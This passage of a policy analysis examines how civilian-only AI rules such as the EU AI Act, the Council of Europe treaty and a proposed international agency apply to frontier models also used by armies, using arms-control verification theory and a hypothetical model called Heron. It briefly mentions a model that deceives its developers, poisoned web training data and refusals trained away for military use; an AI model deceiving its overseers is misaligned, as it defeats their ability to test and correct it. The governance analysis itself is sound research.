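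The Chinese evidence consists mainly of purchasing notices and research papers, and most of the people who interpret them for foreign readers are American analysts or officials. Several want tighter restrictions on Chinese AI or on chip exports. Their policy preferences affect which documents they look for and publicise, though this does not make their findings false.

Readings of Chinese law can go wrong in the same way. Datenna sells tools for checking Chinese companies' links to the state. Its *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) states that Article 8 brings AI "explicitly" into the mobilisation system, but that provision refers to "advanced technologies" and "emerging fields" and does not mention AI. Datenna also states that Article 7 removes any meaningful legal barrier between Chinese companies' data and the military. Article 7 covers data closely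 related to mobilisation, and requires the state to collect it lawfully and keep it secure. Those conditions may prove weak in practice, but Datenna's summary leaves them out.

The gap between the American and Chinese records is widest on whether developers refuse military work. A Chinese developer that turned down the PLA would have good reason to keep quiet, and the refusal would not appear in a purchasing notice. The lack of known refusals is therefore only weak evidence that Chinese developers never refuse.

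## How existing civilian-only rules treat a model with both civilian and military users

Several laws, treaties and proposals cover civilian AI but exclude military AI, and they define the exclusion differently. Some exclude military uses. Others exclude products made only for armed forces, AI built under a state's own authority, or military matters as a subject of discussion. All of them would exclude a missile's guidance software, but whether any civilian rule still applies to a commercial model that an army also runs can depend on the wording.

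### Excluding a military use

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most detailed of these texts. Article 2 excludes AI systems "where and in so far" organisations sell, supply or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers a private contractor doing military work but does not exempt everything a defence ministry does.

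Because of the words "in so far", the EU AI Act can cover a system for some purposes and not for others. Recital 24, part of the Act's preamble, explains how this works. A company that sells a system for both civilian and military purposes must comply with the Act, although armed forces remain free to use the system for military work. If the company sells it only for civilian purposes and an army uses it for military work, that use falls outside the Act. A military system comes under the Act when someone uses it for civilian work, even temporarily. If an army lent its satellite-image software to a flood rescue service, the service would have to ensure that the software complied.

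The recital's opening sentence omits the word "exclusively", which Article 2 includes. The article takes precedence, since a recital only helps courts interpret the law. The difference could matter for a military hospital that uses the same system to treat soldiers and civilians. The Act would probably apply there, because the use is not exclusively military.

The recital gives two reasons for the exclusion. Public international law, which includes the law of war, is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The first reason applies better to targeting software than to a chatbot that fills out an army's travel forms, because the law of war has little to do with administrative work.

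National security is also hard to separate from public security, which includes much ordinary policing and remains under the Act. An agency that searches messages for signs of a planned bombing could plausibly claim to be doing either. According to an article on Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, this will add to legal uncertainty, and a future court ruling could bring the Act's scope into line with earlier case law. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left the military exclusion unchanged.

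The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI treaty for signature in 2024. Article 3 contains the sentence "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The treaty regulates activities from an AI system's design to its retirement, so this exclusion also depends on what people do with the system. But the exclusion omits the word "exclusively", which gives governments more room to argue that a mixed civilian and military activity falls outside the treaty.

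The convention treats national security differently from defence. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights obligations. An army headquarters and an intelligence agency could therefore face different rules when using the same chatbot.

The treaty binds governments, not developers. A government that joins must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting for them. It must also address the risks from other private companies, but can choose how. The treaty has limited reach over the United States and China. The United States signed in 2024, but signing alone does not make its duties binding. China was not among the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the text, none of which was from continental East Asia, according to *Mapping General-Purpose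 AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*.

### Excluding a product or an institution

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act excluded systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", according to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022). Because of the word "developed", the purpose a system was built for would have mattered as well as its use.

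The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2022), a proposed law on the security of digital products, based its national security exemption only on a product's purpose. It excluded products "developed exclusively for national security or military purposes" and those "specifically designed to process classified information". A frontier model built for the general market meets neither description, even when it runs on a classified network. Under this kind of rule, a developer would still have civilian duties for a model it also supplied to the military.

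The European Commission has since described the AI Act as if it contained a similar test. *Scope and objectives*, the Commission's online guide, says that systems "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt. This is misleading for models with both civilian and military users, because Article 2 also exempts an army's purely military use of ChatGPT, which was not designed exclusively for war.

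Trager and colleagues define civilian AI mainly by who builds it, and exclude work under a state's direct authority. Their proposed International AI Organization would certify states rather than companies or models. It would set minimum standards and check whether each state's regulator enforced them. Member states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those states.

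Aviation works in a similar way. A UN agency audits national aviation regulators and publishes the results. If a country falls short, the United States can bar its airlines from American airports. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying a government only if it imposes such trade restrictions on countries that violate the rules.

If the international body certified states, it would not have to decide whether a particular copy of a model is civilian. National regulators would deal with the companies, and Trager and colleagues expect this to make governments less afraid of losing technical secrets. But each regulator would then decide which work is military, and a government that wanted to protect a developer from scrutiny could describe a project as work under state authority. That description would be open to dispute for the Pentagon's prototype agreements, because private companies build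 the prototypes but the Pentagon sets the purpose and pays.

The import ban would have little effect on an army's own model either, because the army does not need to export it. The ban would mainly affect companies that want to sell abroad.

### Excluding a subject of discussion

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, and limited both to the non-military domain. The panel summarises evidence each year, and the dialogue brings governments and others together to discuss policy.

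Neither body can give orders to developers or governments, so the exclusion limits only what the two bodies examine and discuss. The panel could report that a new model can find flaws in software, which is of interest to both hospitals and armies, but a chapter on how armies use that ability would fall outside its mandate. Experts and governments will probably have to settle the boundary when they plan and draft particular reports.

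### Three examples

The table applies the rules to three cases: a public chatbot whose weights also run on a classified network, a version tuned for the military, and an open-weight model that an army downloads. The entry for a product test assumes the rule is worded like the Cyber Resilience Act proposal.

| Rule | Public chatbot with a classified copy | Version tuned for the military | Open-weight model an army downloads |
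|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies to the public service, but not to purely military use of the copy | Does not apply to purely military supply and use; the original model stays under the Act | Applies to the release, but not to the army's military use |
| Product test | Applies | Does not apply if the tuned version counts as a separate product | Applies |
| Council of Europe treaty | Applies to the public service, but not to defence use | Does not apply to defence use | Applies to the release, but not to defence use |
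| Certification of states | Applies, because a company built the model | Does not apply if the army did the tuning; unclear if a company did it under contract | Applies to the developer |
| UN panel and dialogue | Can discuss the model, but not its military use | Outside their mandate | Can discuss the release, but not its military use |

The certification row classifies AI as civilian or military by who builds it. Under Trager and colleagues' other test, which is based on the context of use, the classified copy and the downloaded model would both count as military once soldiers used them.

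Of the five, only the AI Act currently places detailed duties on developers, and those duties still apply when a developer gains a military customer.

### What the developer of a shared chatbot still owes

Suppose a company sells a chatbot to the European public and also installs the underlying model's weights on a European defence ministry's classified network. The Pentagon's use of Claude Gov is similar, except that Claude Gov is a version made for government. The AI Act distinguishes a "system", such as the chatbot, from the general-purpose "model" underneath it, and gives developers separate duties for the model.

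The military exclusion in Article 2 mentions only AI systems, while two research exclusions in the same article mention both systems and models. This suggests that lawmakers did not intend military use to release a developer from its duties for a model it also sells to civilians. This reading is uncertain because Article 2 also protects member states' powers over national security, and a government could argue that a particular demand for information interfered with those powers.

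*Article 53*, published online by the European Commission, sets out a developer's basic duties. The developer must keep technical documentation, including test results, and show it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models. The developer must explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, and must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

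*Article 55* of the EU AI Act places further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable models. Developers must test these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack.

The defence ministry benefits from some of this work, because tests of the public model also provide evidence about a classified copy with the same weights. The incident rule works less well, because the developer may never hear about a chatbot failure during a secret operation and so could not report it. It is also unclear whether the model's "physical infrastructure" includes the ministry's servers, which the developer does not control.

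If the classified network belonged to the Pentagon instead, the developer would have the same EU duties for its European sales, because the Act applies to foreign companies that put models on the EU market. But the Act gives EU regulators no power over the Pentagon's use of its own copy.

### What happens when someone tunes the model

A contractor that fine-tunes a commercial model for an army will rarely take on the developer's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, whoever modifies a model becomes its provider only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification takes more than one-third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, as the law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025).

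The ChatBIT project shows how high this threshold is. If each of its 100,000 or so dialogue records contained 1,000 word fragments and the developers trained the model on the full set three times, it would have processed 300 million fragments. Llama was originally trained on about a trillion, so the additional training was roughly 0.03 percent of the original. The developers would have needed more than a thousand times as much additional training to reach one-third.

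Orrick notes that the one-third threshold does not apply when the original developer tunes the model, and that the developer's later changes are treated as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer must keep the model's documentation up to date, but it is not clear that the documentation has to describe a version supplied only to a defence ministry. European regulators have little basis for asking about a version sold only to the Pentagon, because it never reaches the EU market.

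The Act leaves a substantial gap in testing. Suppose a contractor trains away a model's refusals at an army's request. The developer tested the model before the change, the contractor has changed too little to become a provider, and the Act does not cover the army's use. Nobody therefore owes the AI Office a test of the version soldiers use, although the army's own rules may require one.

### What the developer of an open-weight model still owes

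Publishing a model for free does not by itself exempt a company from the Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company puts a model on the market when it supplies it in the course of commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". If Alibaba supplies a Qwen model in Europe in the course of commercial activity, it has duties there. Those duties do not change if a PLA unit downloads the same weights.

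The Act exempts developers of openly released models from preparing documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training material. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whose developers have to meet all the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

A developer could lose the open-source exemption if its licence bans military use. To qualify, a model's licence must be free and open-source and allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. Meta restricts the use of Llama by banning military use, so a regulator might decide that its licence does not qualify. A developer that banned military use could then face more paperwork than one that allowed all uses.

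For the most capable open-weight models, the duty to test for and reduce risks matters most before release, because the developer cannot recall the weights afterwards. If the developer removes a danger from the weights before release, military users also receive the model without it, although they could later train it back in.

### How civilian rules affect armed forces anyway

Military exclusions protect armed forces from civilian rules less than their wording suggests. Cheverton (2025) argued in *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, a paper for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, that the boundaries of such exclusions are porous at best because civilians and soldiers use the same technology. She thought it a mistake for defence officials to stay out of debates on civilian AI rules.

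Her main concern was what armed forces would be able to buy. Rules for general-purpose models could change what those models can do, even for exempt users. If governments restricted AI in policing, companies might invest less in surveillance and pattern-detection tools that intelligence agencies also want, or charge more for them. Changes in competition law could affect which suppliers were available.

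Cheverton also expected registers of AI models to cause trouble. A government could easily leave a secret military tool off a register, but the commercial model underneath might still be listed, and an adversary could learn something from that entry. Another concern was how judges would interpret civilian law. The law of armed conflict governs AI in military operations, but outside them, those interpretations could affect who is liable when something goes wrong.

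Some of these effects could help armed forces. Cheverton recommended that they adopt civilian technical standards and safety tools where possible, which could save money and help systems work together. For example, military and civilian aircraft may have to share airspace, so similar safety standards would help both.

Two years before Cheverton, Trager and colleagues had welcomed much the same influence of civilian rules on military AI, and thought that people might also come to judge military systems by civilian standards. The two works agree about how civilian rules would affect military systems but worry about different outcomes. Cheverton wrote for readers concerned with keeping a military advantage, and her sponsor, PrimerAI, sells AI to defence agencies. Her examples are mostly predictions, but the mechanism is plausible, since the rules a developer follows shape the commercial model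 that an army buys.

How much a civilian-only rule affects military use depends on whether it changes the model or only the paperwork. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes two opposing views. One is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers extra documents at little cost. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so making a different model for each market would cost too much.

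Some safeguards are also easier to change than others. A developer can loosen a usage policy or turn off monitoring for one military customer without retraining the model, and can adjust refusals with fairly little further training. Removing dangerous material from the original training data is harder to reverse, because restoring what the model would have learned from it may require substantial new training. Civilian rules are therefore more likely to affect a military model's knowledge than how often it refuses requests.

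### How common the exclusions are

Military exclusions recur across the twenty jurisdictions in the August 2026 survey, which shows that the EU is not unusual in excluding military AI. The survey does not count these exclusions. It also leaves out rules written specifically for defence, so it cannot show how many governments regulate military AI separately. Its sample omits the United States and China, whose companies build most of the models in question.

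Prohibitions in the survey's sample concern what somebody does with an AI system almost four times as often as what the system is able to do. If a law regulates only use and excludes military use, it imposes no requirements when an army is the user. Duties on the developer can still apply, but they are rare. Only 22 percent of the provisions mapped in the survey are in binding law, and none of the surveyed jurisdictions outside the EU requires model developers to evaluate their models.

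## Whether entanglement makes a civilian-only mandate incoherent

One objection to a civilian-only agency follows naturally from these cases. If the same model can serve a law firm and a military headquarters, an agency with authority over civilian AI alone may have no definite subject. In steps, the argument is:

1. The agency has authority over civilian AI and none over military AI.
2. The same models, staff and computing serve both civilians and armed forces.
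3. An agency that cannot tell what it governs from what its mandate excludes cannot apply the mandate.
4. Therefore a civilian-only mandate is incoherent.

The conclusion follows only with two more premises. The first is that sharing a model prevents an agency from distinguishing its civilian side from its military side. The second is that a mandate nobody can apply is incoherent. Both depend on what "incoherent" means, and a critic could mean at least three things by it.

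### Three different charges

Taken literally, the claim that a civilian-only mandate is incoherent means that the distinction between civilian and military AI is meaningless. The mandate would be incoherent in this sense if it required the agency both to govern a model and not to govern it.

Trager and colleagues come close to this problem, because they define civilian AI by who builds it in one place and by how people use it in another. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the proposal by Trager, Kreps and Harack, adds a third wording, which excludes systems "built by states for military or intelligence purposes". A company that builds a model for an army under contract is not a state, so the summary arguably leaves that model within the agency's mandate. The full proposal may exclude the model as work under the state's direct authority. An agency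 that used all these definitions at once would contradict itself, but it could avoid this by choosing one.

A critic might instead mean that the line between civilian and military use is clear but nobody can check whether it has been crossed. A ban on importing shirts sewn at night would be easy to understand, but customs officers could not enforce it by looking at the shirts.

The last possibility is that a civilian-only mandate omits the main danger. That would make it inadequate but not incoherent, just as a fire code that exempted fireworks factories would be foolish but still clear and enforceable.

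A better definition would answer the objection about what the mandate means, and better monitoring would answer the one about whether compliance can be checked. If the mandate omits the main danger, only a wider mandate or a separate agreement on military AI would help.

### What arms control theory predicts

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), a study of a similar problem in arms control, points out that almost all technology has civilian and military uses, including technology that states have managed to limit by treaty. Dual use alone therefore cannot explain why some agreements fail, and the paper proposes two variables that might.

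"Distinguishability" is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. It depends on whether the two look different, whether people develop and deploy them differently, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Battleships are highly distinguishable because they have large guns and heavy armour. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could limit them without inspections because intelligence services could see what a shipyard was building.

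"Integration" is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Cheap technology with many uses tends to spread furthest. High integration makes inspections riskier, because inspectors see things that the agreement does not cover. Inspectors checking that a civilian drone factory makes no armed drones may also learn its trade secrets and how many military drones it could build in a war.

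When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, violations are hard to detect, so states need more inspections. But states refuse inspections when the technology is highly integrated into both military and civilian activities, because inspections would disclose too much. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of these problems the "dead zone" and expect it to produce the worst results.

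| | Military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart | Military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects, as with long-range ballistic missiles | Modest prospects: states accept intrusive inspections of a narrow activity, as with nuclear material |
| **Many uses** | Modest prospects: states avoid or restrict inspections, as with warships | Dead zone: agreements fail, as with anti-satellite weapons |

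They tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Nuclear technology shows why integration matters. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so only inspection can reveal which it is doing. But a nuclear plant has little connection with the rest of a country's forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but did not mention any risk to military secrets.

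By the late 1970s, military and civilian satellite technology was hard to tell apart, and inspections risked revealing too much about both. Even a net for clearing debris from orbit looks much like a weapon for capturing satellites. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that inspections could disclose too much about American military and civilian systems. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on such a ban, though they did agree on inspections for missiles.

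Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. A frontier model fits their description well because the military and civilian copies can be identical files, developers train them in the same way, fine-tuning quickly converts one into the other, and an additional copy costs almost nothing. But their forecast for AI extends the theory beyond the weapons they tested it on, and they deliberately set aside other influences on arms control, such as the balance of power.

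The theory also concerns agreements that limit military technology and leave civilian technology free. A civilian-only agency would oversee civilian technology and exempt military technology, so a state would cheat by calling a civilian project military to keep inspectors out, rather than by disguising a military project as civilian, as it would under an arms control treaty. An agency could make this harder by treating every model as civilian until a government formally declared it military. The agency would then need to find undeclared models, but not to work out what each one was for.

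That presumption does not prevent disclosure. An inspector who studies how OpenAI trains its public models also learns about the models behind ChatGPT Mil. The more a military relies on commercial models, the more reason its government has to restrict inspections of the companies, even if the agency never asks to see a military system. This is the most serious problem the theory identifies for a civilian-only agency.

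### How the problem changes from stage to stage

In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024), who worked at OpenAI, applied the two variables to foundation models, the general-purpose class that includes frontier models. He agreed that these models are highly integrated and generally hard to distinguish by use, but he found that distinguishability varies across a model's inputs, its capabilities, the systems built on it and the way people deploy it.

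Inputs reveal the least about whether AI development is civilian or military, because companies and armies use similar algorithms and data, and the same chips can run a climate model or a war simulation. Computing is the most promising input to monitor, since large training runs need unusual amounts of electricity and cooling. Monitoring it can therefore reveal a large training run, but much less about its purpose.

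The more general a model becomes, the harder its capabilities are to classify as civilian or military. Hickey contrasts such models with the Aegis missile defence system, which can stop short- and medium-range missiles but does poorly against longer-range ones. The United States could therefore deploy Aegis against Iran without seeming to threaten Russia's long-range missiles. A state cannot signal such a narrow intention when it deploys a general-purpose model, because the same skill in long-term planning helps both a retailer and a military commander.

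Military use is easier to identify when engineers build a model into equipment, because a missile launcher, for example, is recognisable whatever software it runs. Hickey therefore preferred limits on weapons to limits on models. But limits on weapons are arms control, which a civilian-only agency could not impose.

Hickey also proposed a ratio to measure how much civilian progress raises military capability. If a 10 percent improvement in civilian models raised military capability by 1 percent, the ratio would be 0.1. A ratio near 1 would mean that military capability improved almost as much as civilian models did. Hickey thought the ratio was low in 2024, because armed forces had barely integrated the models and found them unreliable. It is probably higher now that the Pentagon runs commercial models on classified networks, although no one appears to have measured it.

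Indistinguishable military and civilian inputs are a problem for an agency only if its rules require it to tell them apart. A rule that treated all large training runs alike would not require this.

### The premises and the cases

The premise that civilians and armed forces share models is true, but the degree of sharing varies. A PLA unit that downloads Qwen gets the same weights as everyone else. Claude Gov is a version of Claude for government customers, with weaker monitoring and looser terms. A model that Chinese researchers distil from GPT-3.5 contains none of OpenAI's weights. Much other military AI, such as drone navigation software, does not come from a frontier model.

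Staff sharing is well documented only in the United States, where xAI offered the Pentagon its engineers. Sharing staff makes secrets harder to protect during an inspection, but it does not prevent an agency from identifying the model the engineers worked on.

Computing is easier to separate into civilian and military parts. The American developers train their general models for the commercial market first, and copies for classified work run on separate networks. An agency could therefore inspect the training centres without entering the classified ones. That might no longer be possible if companies built their main data centres on military bases. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that inspecting or tracking computing there could be much harder because it might expose sensitive information, and proposes keeping AI data centres apart from sensitive military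 facilities.

The premise that the agency must distinguish civilian from military use to apply its mandate is true of a rule on use. If the agency had to supervise civilian conversations with a model but not military ones, it would need to know who was typing and for what purpose. It would not need this information to apply a rule before the model has any users.

The line between civilian and military AI can have a meaning, because the agency's founders could define civilian AI as any model that a company offers to the public. Public chatbots would plainly meet that definition whether or not an army also used them. It is harder to say whether the agency could check such a line and what it would miss.

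### Rules on training and release

Suppose the agency bars the release of any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing until it has passed specified safety tests. The rule applies to the model regardless of who later uses it. Trager and colleagues favour controls before and during training, because far fewer organisations can train a frontier model than can run one.

A government could try to escape the rule by relabelling a training run as military. This would work for a model that only an army would use. It would work less well for a commercial model, because the company has to sell it to the public to recover its costs, and the rule applies as soon as it does. The agency would still have missed the training, but it could refuse to approve any release without full training records, including those from the period when the model was officially military.

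The IAEA's standard inspection agreement has a procedure for a comparable exemption. A state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military purpose other than explosives, such as fuelling a submarine. It must notify the agency, and inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. A similar rule for AI would not stop relabelling, but it would put each exemption on record. It could work better than the nuclear rule in one respect, because a model, unlike uranium, stays available for inspection after an army takes a copy.

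Relabelling would be harder to counter if a government reserved its best models for the armed forces and let companies release only weaker ones. The agency would then test every public model and know nothing about the most capable systems. This has not happened on any publicly known scale, partly because private money pays for most frontier development.

A government could also train a model in secret without claiming an exemption. An agency that received no declaration of military training from a country therefore could not tell whether the country was doing any. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes the same problem in its research on published rules. Many defence rules are unpublished, so a researcher who finds none cannot tell whether none exist.

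Large training projects are hard to hide completely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes ways to look for them, including satellite and infrared images, records from companies that supply data centres, and inspections of suspect sites. Inspectors could compare a building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, and use cameras to confirm that nobody has moved the chips. Developers can weaken these methods by spreading training over many small sites, but whistleblower programmes and records of who holds each chip could still work.

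The history of other treaties shows that inspectors can miss a large secret programme, but also that a government cannot be sure of keeping one hidden. Wasil and colleagues report that an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002 and that defectors exposed the Soviet Union's biological weapons.

The agency could act on downloadable weights only before a developer published them, so the rule would come too late for the Llama, Qwen and GLM weights that are already public.

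### Clear cases on either side of a blurred line

Another reply is that a line between civilian and military use can be useful even if some cases are hard to place. Civil aviation is a close precedent. The treaty that established the UN's aviation agency covers civil aircraft but not aircraft in military, customs or police service. Boeing builds an airliner and a naval patrol aircraft on the same basic design, and airlines sometimes carry troops. Aviation officials argue about particular flights, but few people would call the agency's mandate incoherent.

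The chemical weapons treaty's rules also depend partly on a chemical's purpose. The treaty prohibits its 193 member states from producing chemical weapons, with exceptions for limited uses, such as medicine and research, according to Wasil and colleagues. Inspectors therefore have to consider what a chemical is for as well as what it is. Vaynman and Volpe write that chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets, as AI developers probably would.

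But both precedents concern physical things. An aircraft can be in only one place at a time and usually has a registration number, while thousands of copies of a model can do civilian and military work at once. Models with both civilian and military uses are also the main case for AI, so an agency that could classify only clear cases, such as homework helpers and missile guidance systems, would settle very little.

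A default rule could deal with many of the shared cases by requiring a company that offers a model to the public to provide the agency with tests and records for that model, even if an army also uses it. The European Union's AI Act appears to work this way, since having a military customer does not release a developer from its duties for the public model. The rule would establish the company's duties, but it would not give the agency any view of the military copy.

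### Keeping the models apart

Governments could also remove the overlap by separating military AI from commercial AI. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argued that this might be necessary for security and civilian safety, rather than to help an international agency. They were particularly concerned about intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

Commercial models learn from huge amounts of text and images that include personal information. Khlaaf and colleagues feared that armed forces could use such models to find and target people, and that adversaries could extract the information from the models' answers. They also warned that an attacker could plant harmful examples in public web pages, which developers would then collect as training data. Military engineers normally want traceability, a record of every component and where it came from. Nobody can fully provide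 this for a model trained on much of the internet by a large, scattered workforce.

They acknowledged that their solution, a model built only for military use, could still make mistakes, and that an adversary who saw enough of its answers might still extract information. They therefore recommended assessing whether such models would be more accurate and better at protecting intelligence.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues for separation mainly to protect civilian research. It asks universities and companies to disclose military funding and to commit to keeping civilian and military staff, models, infrastructure and funds apart. It also cites the law of war, under which a civilian object can become a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action. It is unclear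 how this rule applies to a data centre that serves both students and soldiers.

Full separation would make a civilian-only mandate much easier to apply, but it would be expensive. By the rough estimate given earlier for ChatBIT, training an equivalent model from scratch would take more than 3,000 times as much computing as tuning an existing one. An army would also have to repeat the work whenever commercial models overtook its own, or accept weaker ones.

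Voluntary commitments are unlikely to last under that pressure. Simmons-Edler and colleagues observe that many institutions once made such declarations and have quietly moved away from them. Google's withdrawal of its pledge on weapons and surveillance shows how easily a company can reverse a promise. For open-weight models, a company cannot enforce the separation between civilian and military use at all.

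Separating military models from civilian ones would also reduce the agency's influence. Safer civilian models can make military AI safer, as Trager and colleagues hoped, only if armed forces use them. If armies switched to their own secret models, the line between civilian and military AI would be clearer, but the agency's tests would no longer cover the models soldiers use. The overlap therefore makes the mandate both harder to apply and more useful.

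### Whether "any lawful use" would yield to a treaty

The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" of the models it buys does not by itself put them beyond an agency's reach, because the clause permits only lawful uses and a treaty can change the law. The US government may not welcome international limits, however. The January 2026 memorandum from the Department of War (2026) opens by quoting an executive order that makes American dominance in AI a single policy for prosperity, competitiveness and national security.

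The US Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, alongside federal statutes. The president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting to ratify one. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), however, the Supreme Court held that some ratified treaties bind the United States internationally but have no force in domestic courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. A developer that wanted to rely on an AI treaty against the Pentagon would be much safer with such a law in place.

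If Congress passed a law prohibiting, for example, the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons without a human decision, an "any lawful use" clause would stop covering that use, and nobody would have to renegotiate the contract. In this respect, the clause is easier to reconcile with a treaty than a list of permitted military uses would be.

A civilian-only treaty would not have this effect, because every military use that was lawful before ratification would still be lawful afterwards. The clause would yield to a treaty that limited armed forces, which a civilian-only treaty would not do.

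Such a treaty could still affect the Pentagon through its suppliers. A law implementing it might forbid companies to supply a new model to anyone before testing it. A company would then break the law by delivering an untested model to the Pentagon, even if the Pentagon could lawfully use it. An "any lawful use" clause in the contract would not permit the delivery, because it covers only what the customer may do with the model. Governments would probably ask for an exemption for military deliveries. Whether they got one would matter more to the agency than the wording of the Pentagon's contracts.

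The executive branch would also have considerable power over how the treaty worked, and Congress could override it with a later statute. Executive branch lawyers would usually be the first to interpret the treaty, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. Presidents can change internal policy even more easily. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, a law firm's summary of the presidential memorandum NSPM-11, reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its main directive on autonomous weapons. It also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. A supplier that refused a delivery because of the treaty might therefore risk losing its other government business.

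The clause does not bind a PLA unit that runs downloaded weights, because the unit has no contract with the developer. Only a treaty that bound China's armed forces directly could limit what the unit did with the weights.

### One model from training to classified use

To gauge how much a civilian-only agency could see, suppose a company called Northlight trains a frontier model, Heron, in a member country. The agency's rules require developers to declare large training runs and test models before release. The rules do not cover military projects or any military use.

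Northlight trains Heron for four months in a commercial data centre. It declares the run to its national regulator, which compares the declaration with power use and chip suppliers' records. Northlight already hopes to sell Heron to the defence ministry, but the regulator does not need to know that to check the declaration.

Before release, testers give Heron 200 tasks that involve breaking into computer systems. It completes 120 when Northlight switches off its safeguards and 6 when they are on. The regulator decides that 6 is low enough and approves the release. The agency receives both results.

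The ministry then buys a copy for a classified network. Engineers fine-tune it on intelligence reports and train it to refuse far fewer requests. This takes too little computing to count as a large training run, and the agency's rules exclude it anyway. The agency may know from a public notice that the ministry signed a contract.

A military cyber unit uses the tuned model to plan an attack on an enemy's communications. The model confuses two networks, and the attack shuts down a hospital. The agency learns about the shutdown from the news, but does not learn that Heron contributed to it.

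| Stage | What the agency sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The declaration, power use and chip records | Northlight's plans for military sales, unless it discloses them |
| Release | Test results with and without safeguards | Abilities that the tests did not cover |
| Military tuning | At most, a public contract notice | The new training data, the removed refusals and any new tests |
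| Classified use | Perhaps some public effects | The requests, the answers and the model's part in any accident |

The agency does know something about the military version. The result without safeguards suggests that an army could remove the refusals and have a model able to complete about 120 of the 200 tasks. Tuning on classified data might raise that number, so the test gives a rough minimum. An agency that recorded only the result with safeguards, 6 tasks, would badly underestimate what it had approved.

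If Northlight had published Heron's weights, the agency would have seen the same things during training and release. A foreign army could have downloaded and tuned the model without a contract, so the agency would not have received even the contract notice. If the ministry had declared the whole project military at the start, the agency would have seen nothing until Northlight tried to sell Heron to the public.

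Northlight might also use what it learns from the ministry to change the civilian model. If its engineers learned why Heron confused the two networks, they could correct the fault in the next public version. The agency would test that version without knowing why it had changed. Meanwhile, hospitals and banks using the current version might be exposed to the same fault, and secrecy could prevent Northlight from warning them.

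The objection that nobody can check the line between civilian and military work is therefore correct for Heron's military tuning and use, but largely wrong for its training and release. A mandate limited to training and release would be workable as long as governments did not abuse the military exemption.

### The dangers left outside

The objection that a civilian-only mandate leaves out military AI is the hardest to answer, and Trager and colleagues, who proposed such a mandate, concede much of it. They write that armed forces control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities, and that military competition can be much more severe than competition between firms. They expect states that lag in the technology to have perhaps the strongest reasons to neglect safety. Their case for starting with civilian AI does not depend on military AI being safe.

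How much a civilian-only agency would miss depends on the danger. If a model can help design a biological weapon, or deceives its developers, tests before release might reveal it whether the eventual user is a company or an army. But these tests cannot show whether a commander will trust a wrong answer under pressure, or whether two armies' systems will react to each other in ways that start a conflict. Those dangers arise from military use, over which the agency would have no authority.

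Safeguards inside the armed forces may not make up for a lack of international inspection. *Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026), a legal commentary on the Pentagon's January memorandum, argues that "any lawful use" terms shift responsibility for managing risk from the developer to the government. If the developer may not set limits and an international agency may not inspect military use, the Pentagon's own checks matter more. But the memorandum treats testing and security approvals as possible "blockers" and creates a board that can waive them.

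A separate arrangement for military AI might not need inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could set rules for how they use a technology when they cannot verify who has it. States can often observe an attack even if they cannot inspect the software behind it. But they can respond only after the damage is done, and they might not know who was responsible for a cyberattack.

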